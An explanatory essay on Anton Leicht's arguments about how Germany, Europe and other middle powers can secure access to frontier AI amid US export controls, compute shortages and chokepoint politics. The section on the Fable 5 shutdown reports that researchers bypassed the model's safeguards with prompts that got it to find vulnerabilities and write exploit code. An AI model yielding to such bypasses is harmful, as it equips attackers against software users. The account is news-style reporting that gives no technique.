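# Anton Leicht on AI strategy for Germany, Europe and other middle powers

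## Why Leicht thinks access to the best AI is insecure

Anton Leicht studies the political economy of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He previously worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to his Carnegie profile, *Anton Leicht*. In his newsletter, Threading the Needle, he asks what countries without a leading AI developer should do about AI.

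Leicht sorts countries by their position in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. A middle power is a country, or the EU as a bloc, with real economic weight but no frontier lab. In his June 2025 essay *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht roughly equated the middle powers with the G20 group of large economies minus the US and China, with Britain somewhat ahead of the rest.

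### Risks without benefits

AI policy usually aims to capture the technology's benefits and limit its risks. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that most countries should expect, by default, to get all of the risk and as little of the benefit as possible.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, Leicht argues that AI's harms cross borders more easily than its benefits. Criminals anywhere can use AI against victims anywhere, and companies that use it well can undercut exporters in countries that don't. The benefits depend more on where the labs are. Washington can tax the American labs and spend the money on workers who lose their jobs, and it has a say in whom the labs serve first. Leicht expects other countries to keep growing at about the old pace rather than become poor, but to fall so far behind the centre that they have little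 to offer and no influence. The essay assumes, without arguing for it, that AI progress continues, that American labs collect most of the gains, and that the result transforms the economy.

In 2025 Leicht thought that middle-power governments had not grasped how fast AI was moving. His main evidence was their silence over the diffusion framework, a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced chips accordingly. The rule put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers, yet Leicht saw no outrage and no high-level bargaining. He thought only the United Arab Emirates had negotiated seriously, using its money and energy as leverage. This evidence is thin, because the Trump administration scrapped the rule within months and governments can complain in private.

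In the same essay, Leicht warned that Washington might next control who could use American models over the internet, although the Trump administration did not yet seem inclined to do so. This warning has held up better, as the administration imposed such controls five days short of a year later. In *The Delhi Gap* (February 2026), he argued that accidents and economic effects lag so far behind the models' abilities that a country that waits for them as proof will act far too late.

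### Why a good-enough model might not do

In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), Leicht argues that access to the very best models matters for firms, the state and national security. He is answering the objection that a slightly older model might serve a tax office or a machine builder perfectly well.

Leicht expects AI to shrink the margins on which firms compete, so that a company with a weaker model loses business to one with a stronger model. His examples are high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds, and AI development itself. He also thinks people and companies with good AI can send regulators and courts more filings, legal challenges and synthetic media than officials with weaker tools can process. In security, he assumes that attackers will have tools close to the frontier, because they can steal models, bypass safeguards or download open models, so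 a country that defends itself with weaker tools will be at a disadvantage.

The case for firms is the weakest of these. Trading desks and AI labs are unusual businesses, and what is true of them may not be true of pump makers or insurers. Leicht claims only decent odds that the best models will matter in at least some of these areas, but he thinks those odds are high enough that a responsible government should not give up access to them.

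### What limits the supply

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. According to Leicht, the initial list for this programme, Project Glasswing, included no firm or government outside the US. When Anthropic wanted to widen the list, the US government intervened, citing security and scarce computing power. OpenAI soon restricted its own cybersecurity model in a similar way. The EU got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

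In *Cut Off*, published in May 2026, Leicht argues that this was the start of a trend. He sees three constraints on access and thinks they reinforce one another.

Leicht's first reason is security. A lab with a dangerous new model has reason to release it first to defenders, then to customers it trusts, and to the public only when it is no longer the best model. Labs also want to stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leicht believes distillation partly explains the success of fast followers, developers such as China's DeepSeek that copy and refine what worked at the frontier. He put them six to nine months behind it. A lab that has half a year to recover its research costs before a copy appears will start to check its customers more closely, especially foreign ones.

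A shortage of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, also limits access. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but a lab needs compute every time a model answers a request, which is known as inference. There is good evidence of a shortage. Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at peak hours in March 2026, according to AI Frontiers, and by May it had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. A large market therefore gives a country less influence over a lab than it once gave over Microsoft. Leicht also points to the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on American chips, and suspects that politicians could extend the idea to the output of American models.

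The US government is the remaining constraint. Once officials decide who may use a model on security grounds, they can use the same power for other purposes. An intelligence agency might delay a release while it exploits the software flaws the model has found. Trade negotiators might threaten to withhold access. The Trump administration has already brought intelligence and food standards into unrelated talks.

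Leicht argues that falling prices will not solve the problem, though many people outside the industry expect them to. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and he accepts that the cost of any given level of ability drops quickly. But he expects that when next year's buyer gets Mythos-level work cheaply, rivals will already be using Mythos's successor, which will cost more than Mythos did. *Cut Off* contains no price data to support the claim that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, though the compute shortage makes it plausible. The claim also matters only if last year's ability is not enough.

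Leicht therefore predicts that access to each new model will be staggered. American security agencies will get it first, followed by trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then by customers who pass strict identity checks. Everyone else will get unrestricted use at about the time the next model starts the same process.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

A month after *Cut Off*, the US government took a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their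 report, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. It came as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

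Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details, and argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that no lab could release a new model under the same standard. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models.

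On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers worldwide regained Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and compute for joint research.

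The episode confirmed part of Leicht's forecast, that one letter from Washington can end foreign access to a frontier model the same evening. It is much less clear that anyone meant to put allies at a disadvantage, and Leicht thought nobody did. *The Moonshot*, an essay he wrote within days of the order, puts the cost of an allied frontier project at about $500 billion and describes the allies as collateral damage. In his account, officials had a domestic worry about cybersecurity, and export controls were the strongest tool available. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Tom Reed recorded on 19 June, he called the shutdown a "red herring" for the question of equal access, since Americans had lost Fable 5 as well.

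Two details fit poorly with that reading. Reed cited Wired's reporting that the government had acted partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China. If that is right, foreign access was part of the dispute from the start. A week after the interview, Mythos 5 came back to American organisations first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. For at least those few days, access depended on nationality, much as *Cut Off* had predicted.

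The reversal is hard to interpret. A long ban may do the US too much harm. AI Frontiers predicted a quick settlement because the order also shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needs to build its next models. Or Washington may simply have got what it wanted. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The reversal didn't establish a general rule. The government's role in vetting new models was still unsettled on the day the controls ended, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

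### Whether open models are enough

Insecure access to the best AI matters less if a country can download a model that is nearly as good. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model (Leicht usually says "open-source"), and the US government cannot switch off a copy that is already running in Frankfurt.

Several writers think that such models are good enough for most purposes. During the shutdown, AI Frontiers pointed out that few tasks in the European economy needed Anthropic's strongest models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained free of controls, and that many businesses already preferred cheaper Chinese models. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a February 2026 article on WiredGov, argues that in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, deploying a near-frontier model at scale matters more than having the best one. *Three theses on AI value capture*, in the newsletter Silicon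 Continent, argues that most organisations are short of redesigned workflows, proprietary data and the authority to overcome resistance, not of intelligence, and that compared with these, moving from a six-month-old model to today's best adds little.

Estimates of the gap are rough and date from the first half of 2026. Leicht wrote in February that open models were usually a generation behind, in May that fast followers were six to nine months behind, and in June that the gap in open source was four months. Axios reported at the end of June that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, which is roughly one step below the top and answers when Fable 5's filters block a request. Anthropic also found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the disputed Fable results, but Haiku 4.5 can largely pass the same test, so the result is weak evidence of how close Kimi K2.7 is to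 the frontier.

Being one step behind the best AI is probably too far behind in cyber defence, though the argument needs amending. If attackers rely on open models, as Leicht partly assumes, a defender with the same open model is level with them. A frontier model gives the defender some months to find and fix flaws before the attackers' tools catch up. American firms got that time with Mythos in April, while the EU had to wait for it. Leicht concedes that, for now, a short delay mostly doesn't matter in industrial research. He told 80,000 Hours that if a product needs 24 months to get off the production line, it hardly matters that a competitor discovered the right material a few months earlier. He expects the lead to start compounding once factories are more automated and each improvement feeds into the next, but nobody can check that prediction yet.

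He also replies that the gap will widen. Followers have kept close because they could see which abilities the leaders were working on and distil their models. If the labs reserve their best systems for a few customers, followers will no longer see what they are trying to match. They are also falling behind on compute. Five American technology companies alone are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. And the labs use their strongest models to build the next ones while denying that use to others, as Anthropic already does with Fable 5.

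The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence up to the summer was mixed. Leicht wrote that Chinese firms seemed to be abandoning open release, while Axios found that they were still publishing strong open-weight models. Mythos is an early test of the argument because Anthropic kept it from nearly everyone between April and June, which left firms trying to catch up with little to copy. Axios reported that by the end of June China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos but did not yet have one.

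## How a country could secure access to foreign models

A country that doesn't want to rely on open models has to buy frontier AI from abroad, on terms the seller can't easily change. Leicht explained how to do this in *Import Imperatives*, a companion to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). He also co-wrote that report, which is about how Washington should promote AI exports to its allies.

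### Framework agreements

According to Leicht, middle powers mostly import AI by using foreign open models, paying for ordinary subscriptions, or using an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the lab's computers. He considers subscriptions and API contracts too weak for something a whole economy may come to need. Customers usually can't enforce the conditions of access. They have little room to negotiate how the lab treats confidential data, and no assurance that they can move their work to a rival's model. The sellers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and the models they offer.

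Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the main labs. Under such an agreement, the state would buy AI for its own use and obtain guarantees and conditions for the contracts that the country's firms sign with the lab. A machine builder in Stuttgart would still buy a subscription or an API contract, but the agreement might already settle how long a model stays available, who may see the firm's design data and who gets served first in a shortage.

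Existing deals only partly secure access to foreign models. OpenAI has signed agreements with several countries under the name Stargate, but Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a national economy. He thought the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the US came closest. In *Forging a Pax Silica* (2025), he noted that it had stalled that December, apparently because the US wanted British concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues.

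The US has its own reasons to want such agreements. The export report warns that China is moving into new AI markets and urges the US to become the default supplier first, using diplomacy, finance and the coordination of exporters. Leicht adds in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that wide use abroad would bring American companies revenue and help them improve their products. But the two sides' interests only partly overlap. The report calls for embedding American technology and standards before anyone else has a credible offer, while an importer wants to stay free to switch suppliers. The US government's export programme also serves the sellers, and the benefits it offers them include no commitment to buyers. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the selected groups of companies can get financing, preferential export licences and official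 help in winning deals.

### Price rises, shortages and cut-offs

Leicht separates three risks because protection against a mild one may be useless against a severe one, and the stronger protection is too expensive to buy just for a mild risk.

The mildest risk is that a lab behaves like an annoying software vendor, raising its prices or no longer selling its full-strength model the next year. Countries can protect themselves by being able to switch to another lab's model. Governments can insist on a choice of models when they negotiate data-centre deals. They can also pay for independent "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to a firm's tools and documents, so that firms can change models. Leicht expects labs to favour exporting chips of their own design, which tie customers to the lab, and thinks importers should prefer general-purpose chips. These measures work only while several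 labs have comparable models and spare capacity. In a general shortage, all the labs may raise their prices.

A supplier might also restrict supply, which Leicht compares to the behaviour of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. The supplier could hold back computing power to keep prices up, or redirect it to its domestic customers and the training of new models. A country can't stockpile AI as it can oil, and a supplier can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. Leicht recommends buying inference from many places, including Norway, the Gulf and hyperscalers' local data centres. Enough domestic compute would protect a country better, but it would be expensive.

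Buying from many places protects a country less against US restrictions than against a local bottleneck, because most of these sites depend on American chips, models or both. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of American technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). Such a law could apply to a German firm that rents American chips in Norway.

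The worst case is a complete cut-off, which Leicht compares to dependence on Russia. He thinks an exporter would do this only as a last resort, because it would ruin its own credibility and its companies' foreign business for a long time, but he accepts that importers can't rule it out. He thinks a country that ran its economy on its own models and chips as a precaution would go broke, because it would be paying for wartime infrastructure in peacetime.

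Leicht suggests two partial protections. Highly secure national data centres, with suitable contracts, could run the models that the security services need. Allies could also keep a fast follower such as France's Mistral in business as a shared fallback. After a cut-off, a secure data centre might keep running the model it already had, but it wouldn't receive the next one. The fallback would keep offices and hospitals working, but its model would be weaker, and if he is right about competition, that would put exporters at a disadvantage.

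### Trading data centres for access

Labs are short of computing power, and some allies can offer sites and electricity. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a trade, usually called compute-for-access. A country gives American hyperscalers favourable terms for data centres, such as subsidised energy, and receives a contractual guarantee of access to frontier AI in return.

In a hypothetical example, an American hyperscaler builds a 500-megawatt data centre in Brandenburg, and an American lab runs its models there. The site would cost about $25 billion, based on the cost per gigawatt implied by Leicht's figures for an allied frontier project. Germany contributes quick permits, a grid connection and cheap power. In return, the lab reserves part of the site's capacity for German firms and authorities and promises that they can buy each new model as soon as American customers can.

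If the lab broke its promise and Germany withdrew the power, the investors would have an idle data centre in the middle of a compute shortage. Germany would lose too, since it would still have no access and would have given up the tax revenue and whatever it had spent on the grid. The threat is weaker because much of the $25 billion is in chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere. It is also weaker if the hyperscaler owns the site but the lab made the promise, because the loss then falls on the hyperscaler unless the contracts tie the two together.

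If Washington forbids the lab to serve Germans, the lab has to obey, as Anthropic did in June. If Germany then cuts the power to the data centres, it punishes companies that wanted to deliver, and it still has no model. Leicht is counting on the companies to lobby their own government against restrictions, because they would rather earn money from their foreign data centres than see them stand empty. Lobbying might prevent an order or shorten it, but Germany would still lose access when an order took effect.

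One site in Brandenburg wouldn't create much of a lobby either. The Future Society puts the EU's share of global AI supercomputing capacity at around 5%, against roughly 75% for the US, and notes that some kinds of leverage may appear only above a certain scale. The most ambitious proposals it discusses would have Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute, or more than 50 gigawatts, which is about a hundred times the capacity of the Brandenburg site.

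The investors would also want compensation for the risk that Germany one day turns off the power. Leicht accepts this and expects the rush for capacity to make a deal possible. He has been more sceptical about data centres in general. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that hosting can be lucrative with lasting commitments from labs, but doubted that government-driven projects in countries with high energy prices would earn much from renting out capacity ad hoc. Compute-for-access would provide that commitment, but German electricity would still be expensive and the taxpayer would cover the difference.

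Norway and the United Arab Emirates are better placed. Grimm explains in *Building liberal compute* that OpenAI's Norwegian site will have 520 megawatts of capacity and draw on cheap hydropower in an area with little local demand and poor transmission lines. The planned Emirati site is almost ten times as large. Leicht counts both Norway and the Gulf as useful sources of inference, but in *Datacenter Delusions*, written after the UAE's big chip deal of May 2025, he asked whether any country could really become an "AI oil state".

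The UAE may have obtained the most. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), it used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win privileged access to American AI. That access can still end, and there is no clear evidence that any signed deal contains an enforceable guarantee of access. In August 2026 The Future Society still listed whether compute can secure such a guarantee as a question for research. The June shutdown didn't settle the question, because the order concerned Anthropic's models and the Stargate sites are part of OpenAI's programme.

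The idea has nevertheless gained supporters in Europe. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) is a fictional account of Europe's decline through AI. Its first recommendation is to bring tens of gigawatts of compute to Europe with American partners, under European jurisdiction and with guaranteed access. In the story, Washington begins rationing frontier AI by country in 2029. The Parliament Magazine noted in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the real order against Anthropic came two days after the story was published.

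A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, objects that the scenario dwells on the horror of depending on America and then recommends more American infrastructure in return for a vague promise. The economist Cristina Caffarra calls Leicht's version of the proposal vassalage in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). The objection is fair as long as the promise stays vague. Leicht answers that the investors would have something to lose, but this is true only if the contract lets the host country act against them and the sites are large enough to matter.

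Frederike argues in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that the scenario considers only the mistake of ignoring a real danger, and leaves out the mistake of Europe committing itself to plans for a danger that never comes. If Germany made the second mistake, it would subsidise electricity for years in exchange for models that anyone could have bought.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

US allies also control several chokepoints, steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can block it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need, and other allies supply raw materials.

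Leicht thinks chokepoints such as ASML's chipmaking machines are of limited use under normal conditions, and he dismisses most talk of using them as bluster. A government that threatened on its own to stop ASML's deliveries whenever Washington restricts a model would be exposed to American pressure on trade and security. Stopping deliveries would also take a long time to have an effect, because chip factories could keep working with the machines they already have, while Washington can cut off a model in an evening. And Europe would be reducing the supply of chips that it needs itself.

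The leverage may not last, either. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht points out that the US wants to bring home the same industries that make its allies useful to it. If ASML shared enough technology for Americans to build EUV machines, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. He compares this with European firms that exported machinery to China and later faced Chinese copies.

Leicht thinks the threat might work in one situation. In *The Moonshot*, the coalition of democracies behind the allied frontier project would need about three million Nvidia chips. Washington could easily block the sale, since it has the legal powers and one American company controls the supply. The coalition would respond to a ban by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield".

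The shield would be stronger than an ordinary threat from The Hague or Brussels because the whole coalition would back it and because it would put pressure on Nvidia, which can't stay in business without these supplies and has influence in the White House. The demand is also small, since Washington would only have to let Nvidia go on selling chips. Leicht expects American officials to regard the project as hopeless and to tolerate it rather than endanger their own supply.

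He calls this a highly risky bet, partly because a coalition that uses its leverage to protect the project can't also use it to secure access to American models. His doubt that South Korea or Japan would reliably join suggests an even greater risk, since the coalition would have little leverage over memory chips without South Korea. The protection would also weaken as the project succeeded, because success would give American officials a reason to stop it.

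### Siding with the United States

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (July 2025), written before Leicht told middle powers to choose a side, argues that whether they can stay neutral depends on what the US and China want from AI. If both treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a country has to pick one as its patron. It must then guard its data centres, enforce export controls, and be useful enough that cutting it off would hurt the patron. If both treat AI like oil and want to sell it, a country needs only enough revenue to buy it, and can balance between them as India often has.

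The hardest case is one in which the US withholds the best models while China offers cheap, open ones that are about six months behind. A country that takes the Chinese offer saves money, but may find out later that it needed the better models for defence or to compete.

By December, Leicht clearly preferred an alliance based on mutual need. The State Department had just announced Pax Silica, an initiative that offers allies a part in American AI in exchange for semiconductors, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he welcomed the idea behind it. He thought shared values had proved too weak to survive changes of government, and that a Democratic administration might also hold back exports on security grounds. He also thinks German voters would accept building industrial components with American AI much more readily than paying for a German frontier model.

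His case against China is weaker. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warned that Chinese-built AI infrastructure would bring political and economic lock-in, and in *Import Imperatives* he doubted that Chinese firms would keep releasing strong open models once other countries depended on them. Similar worries apply to American suppliers, so the main advantage of the US in his framework is that its models are better. He concedes that some countries will do well by playing the two powers off against each other.

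Leicht also saw early on what could go wrong with the American offer. If Washington mixes technology deals with unrelated demands, as it did with Britain, allies will doubt every deal. A bargain that concerns 1% of a country's economy is also much easier to defend to voters than one that concerns 20%. After the June shutdown, he wrote in *The Moonshot* that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", but still called access deals and mutual dependence the best available option. By then he described the strategy as a reasonably hedged bet, a more modest claim than he had made for Pax Silica.

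### Harder and softer bargains

Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the more extreme forecast that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that the US could end up with about 99% of world output. Like Leicht, it recommends trading data centres for access. It also recommends that middle powers buy large stakes in the labs and support American foreign policy in return for equal commercial terms and comparable access for their armed forces.

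Forethought differs most from Leicht over China. It argues that allies have nothing to bargain with unless they can credibly threaten to leave, so they should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the US refuses them access. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. As a last safeguard, they would press for a superintelligence designed to refuse to help crush other nations. Forethought admits that the chip threat is far outside what governments would consider today.

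It does identify a weakness in Leicht's position, since an ally that has ruled out China in advance has less to threaten with. But the threat could easily backfire, because American security officials would have an excellent reason to withhold their best models from a country preparing to supply China with chips.

Chatham House recommends a milder arrangement, "informed dependence", for countries that side with one superpower. The two governments write down what each owes the other, including when either may suspend the deal. The weaker partner keeps enough experts to check the foreign systems, as well as the option to leave. This is close to Leicht's framework agreement, although Chatham House treats alignment as only one of four paths. Another is hedging, in which a country uses several suppliers and negotiates replacements in advance. Hedging suits technically capable countries such as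 Japan and Singapore, but combining American, Chinese and European systems may make all three suppliers suspicious.

Pooling chokepoints is meant to solve the problem of a country acting alone. Juijn and colleagues want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Together they could demand access to frontier AI, or safer models. Brookings likewise argues that middle powers can collectively preserve some choice that none of them has alone.

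Such a group would be hard to hold together. In the *Europe 2031* story, other EU members give the Dutch little support when Washington forces them to stop selling older ASML machines to China. A later vote on trade retaliation falls short of the required majority, and in 2031 the White House issues an ultimatum demanding control of ASML. Leicht expects Washington to use similar tactics against a real coalition. It could, for example, offer Britain large data-centre investments and exemptions from export controls in return for staying out.

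### Import deals in four possible futures

Whether a guarantee is worth what a country gives up for it depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues describe four scenarios, based on whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, is large or small. Winter-Levy also co-wrote the export report with Leicht, so the paper is hardly an independent check on Leicht's views, but its scenarios can be used to test them.

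If the gap is small, a guarantee of access is of little use, and Germany would have subsidised its Brandenburg data centre for no strategic gain. If progress is also slow, ordinary subscriptions are probably enough. If progress is fast, being able to switch suppliers matters more, because this year's best supplier may not be next year's, and a long contract with one lab could do harm.

Import deals look best when the gap is large and progress is slow. A large gap makes better models worth paying for, while slow progress leaves time to build a data centre and earn back the investment, and for governments to renegotiate when a deal goes wrong.

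Winter-Levy and his co-authors use the name "Chokepoint World" for a scenario with a large gap and fast progress. A guarantee is least reliable in this scenario, even though a country needs it most, because the US has both the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. Something similar happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when the June order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Switching to another American lab doesn't help against such an order, and a fallback developer would be far behind. For this scenario, the Carnegie paper suggests finding a place in the supply chain that makes the US reluctant to cut a country off. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think such positions are valuable in almost every other scenario too, which makes them considerably more confident in chokepoints than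 Leicht is.

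## Building a frontier model or using imported ones in industry

Every import deal leaves a country dependent on a foreign company and that company's government. In February 2026, Leicht thought the alternative, building a frontier model at home, was hopeless. A frontier lab needs capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for the next round. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht wrote that every country except the US and China was already too far behind on all of these. Even the most ambitious projects elsewhere aimed to match the computing power America had the year before.

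### National champions and borrowed labs

Leicht worried more about countries that half succeed. Companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build decent models as fast followers, and their governments treat them as national champions. A government that ignores AI may change course after a shock, but one that has just put a few hundred million into a champion is told that things are going well and waits another year, because admitting failure would be embarrassing. By the time the money runs out, it may be too late to negotiate for imports.

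Governments also tend to protect their champions by making people use their products. Leicht jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log into a home-grown substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the phone. A firm that had to use a second-rate AI model would lose business. He would give champions limited support that doesn't come at the expense of imports, and end it if they spend money without results. He names no government that has delayed a better AI policy for this reason, so his warning about delay is a plausible guess about how ministries behave.

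In March 2026 some Europeans began to talk about moving Anthropic to Europe as a shortcut to having a frontier lab. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from work for the Pentagon and its contractors. Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a lab is mostly compute, with a thin layer of people around it. Anthropic had about a million Amazon chips coming online at one 2.2-gigawatt campus, while the EU's entire public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips. Washington could also stop a lab that had moved abroad from using its American data centres. Anthropic also needed American investors for the public share sale it was preparing.

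He suggested attracting part of a lab's business instead. Governments could offer it contracts in public administration, permission to train on copyrighted material as freely as in the US, and competitive taxes. If a lab expanded in Europe on these terms, the host country would gain some tax revenue and some influence over the company, though the models would still come from an American firm.

### The moonshot

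The Fable 5 shutdown in June led Leicht to take the idea of building more seriously. *The Moonshot* starts from the premises that the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that no ally can rely on American access. If both are true, a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one, and any reasonable government would want its own at almost any price. Leicht says he doubts the premises but thinks the evidence for both is growing. His February objections about cost still hold, but they matter less if a state needs the model to survive and doesn't expect to earn the money back.

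Leicht offers the essay as either a plan or a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that defeats an idea by showing that it leads to absurd conclusions. He predicts that none of it will happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share.

The project would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Since Washington would try to buy off individual members, each would commit most of its money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably. Researchers with a strong record would run the project like a private lab, and the governments would own shares in it, as some European governments do in the aircraft maker Airbus. Each government would also appoint a senior "czar" to help the researchers and the ministries understand each other. Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model within two years if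 all went well.

He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and 5–6 gigawatts of capacity |
| Energy and grid | 13 | 3 for running costs, 10 for power plants and grid improvements |
| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
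| Existing AI companies | 25 | Teams, data and intellectual property from roughly half the sector |
| Staff | 65 | Founders, researchers and engineers, including compensation for shares they give up |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding models for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

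Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost only $3–4.8 billion over four years. His electricity figure looks too low. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $3 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, so his budget for running costs would cover roughly one year at full power. Correcting these two figures wouldn't change the total much.

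The figure for chips and data centres matters far more, because it makes up more than half the budget. Leicht bases it on what one major American lab has already scheduled. But Silicon Continent cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that frontier training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the cost would rise almost sixfold in the two years before the project released its first frontier model. Leicht's February objection that the target keeps moving therefore also applies to his own budget.

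The project would also have to stay at the frontier, and Leicht expects one successful model to help for only about three months. He hopes governments would be the first customers and private firms would follow, if necessary because the coalition favoured the project's models over American ones. He had criticised this kind of protection in February, and accepts it here only because the protected model would be as good as the foreign ones.

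The coalition could raise the $125 billion a year that the project would cost if it wanted to, since that is roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. It would be harder to get the Nvidia chips and AI agents that Americans control. The coalition would have to use its own chokepoints to keep the chips coming. Agents already do much of the coding in a frontier lab, and the project might have to rent them from the companies it is trying to catch. Anthropic restricts the use of its strongest models for building rival ones. The project would also depend on hiring people from those companies, who would bring their employers' methods with them. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become less useful as labs keep more of their work secret from their own staff.

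### Whether to settle for second best

Leicht thinks that staying a few months behind the frontier, though cheaper, would not help Europe in the situation where it would want its own model. If the US shares its best models with few others, and winning depends on having them, Europe would lose anyway with a model that is six months behind, and the gap would probably widen. If anyone can buy the best models, Europe can import them and spend the money on putting them to use.

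He also told 80,000 Hours that "fast follower" can mean two things. A company might do all its own research but be four months slower, which costs almost as much as leading and earns much less. Or it might copy the leaders, which works only while it can see what they are doing. He thinks the US government wouldn't welcome an open model of either sort, because criminals would get each dangerous ability within months and American labs would have little time to sell a model before a free one undercut it.

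Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo nevertheless recommend in Silicon Continent that a coalition of middle powers fund such a model, which would be open-weight and one or two tiers behind the frontier. They think most of the value will go to firms that reorganise their work around AI, as long as the labs have to compete on price, which open models force them to do. When they wrote, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A shared model would preserve some of that pressure if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, and it would give countries something to use if Washington rationed access.

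One reader replied that if models are becoming cheap, governments should support firms that use them and leave model-building alone. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answered that nobody can be sure they will stay cheap. Leicht's dilemma has a similar weakness, because future access is uncertain too. He considers a frontier that is closed for good and one that is open, but access may also close temporarily, as it did for 18 days in June, or only for certain uses. A government has to decide whether to pay for a fallback before it knows which of these will happen. A hospital that loses its American model overnight needs a fallback that works the next morning, even if it is a year old.

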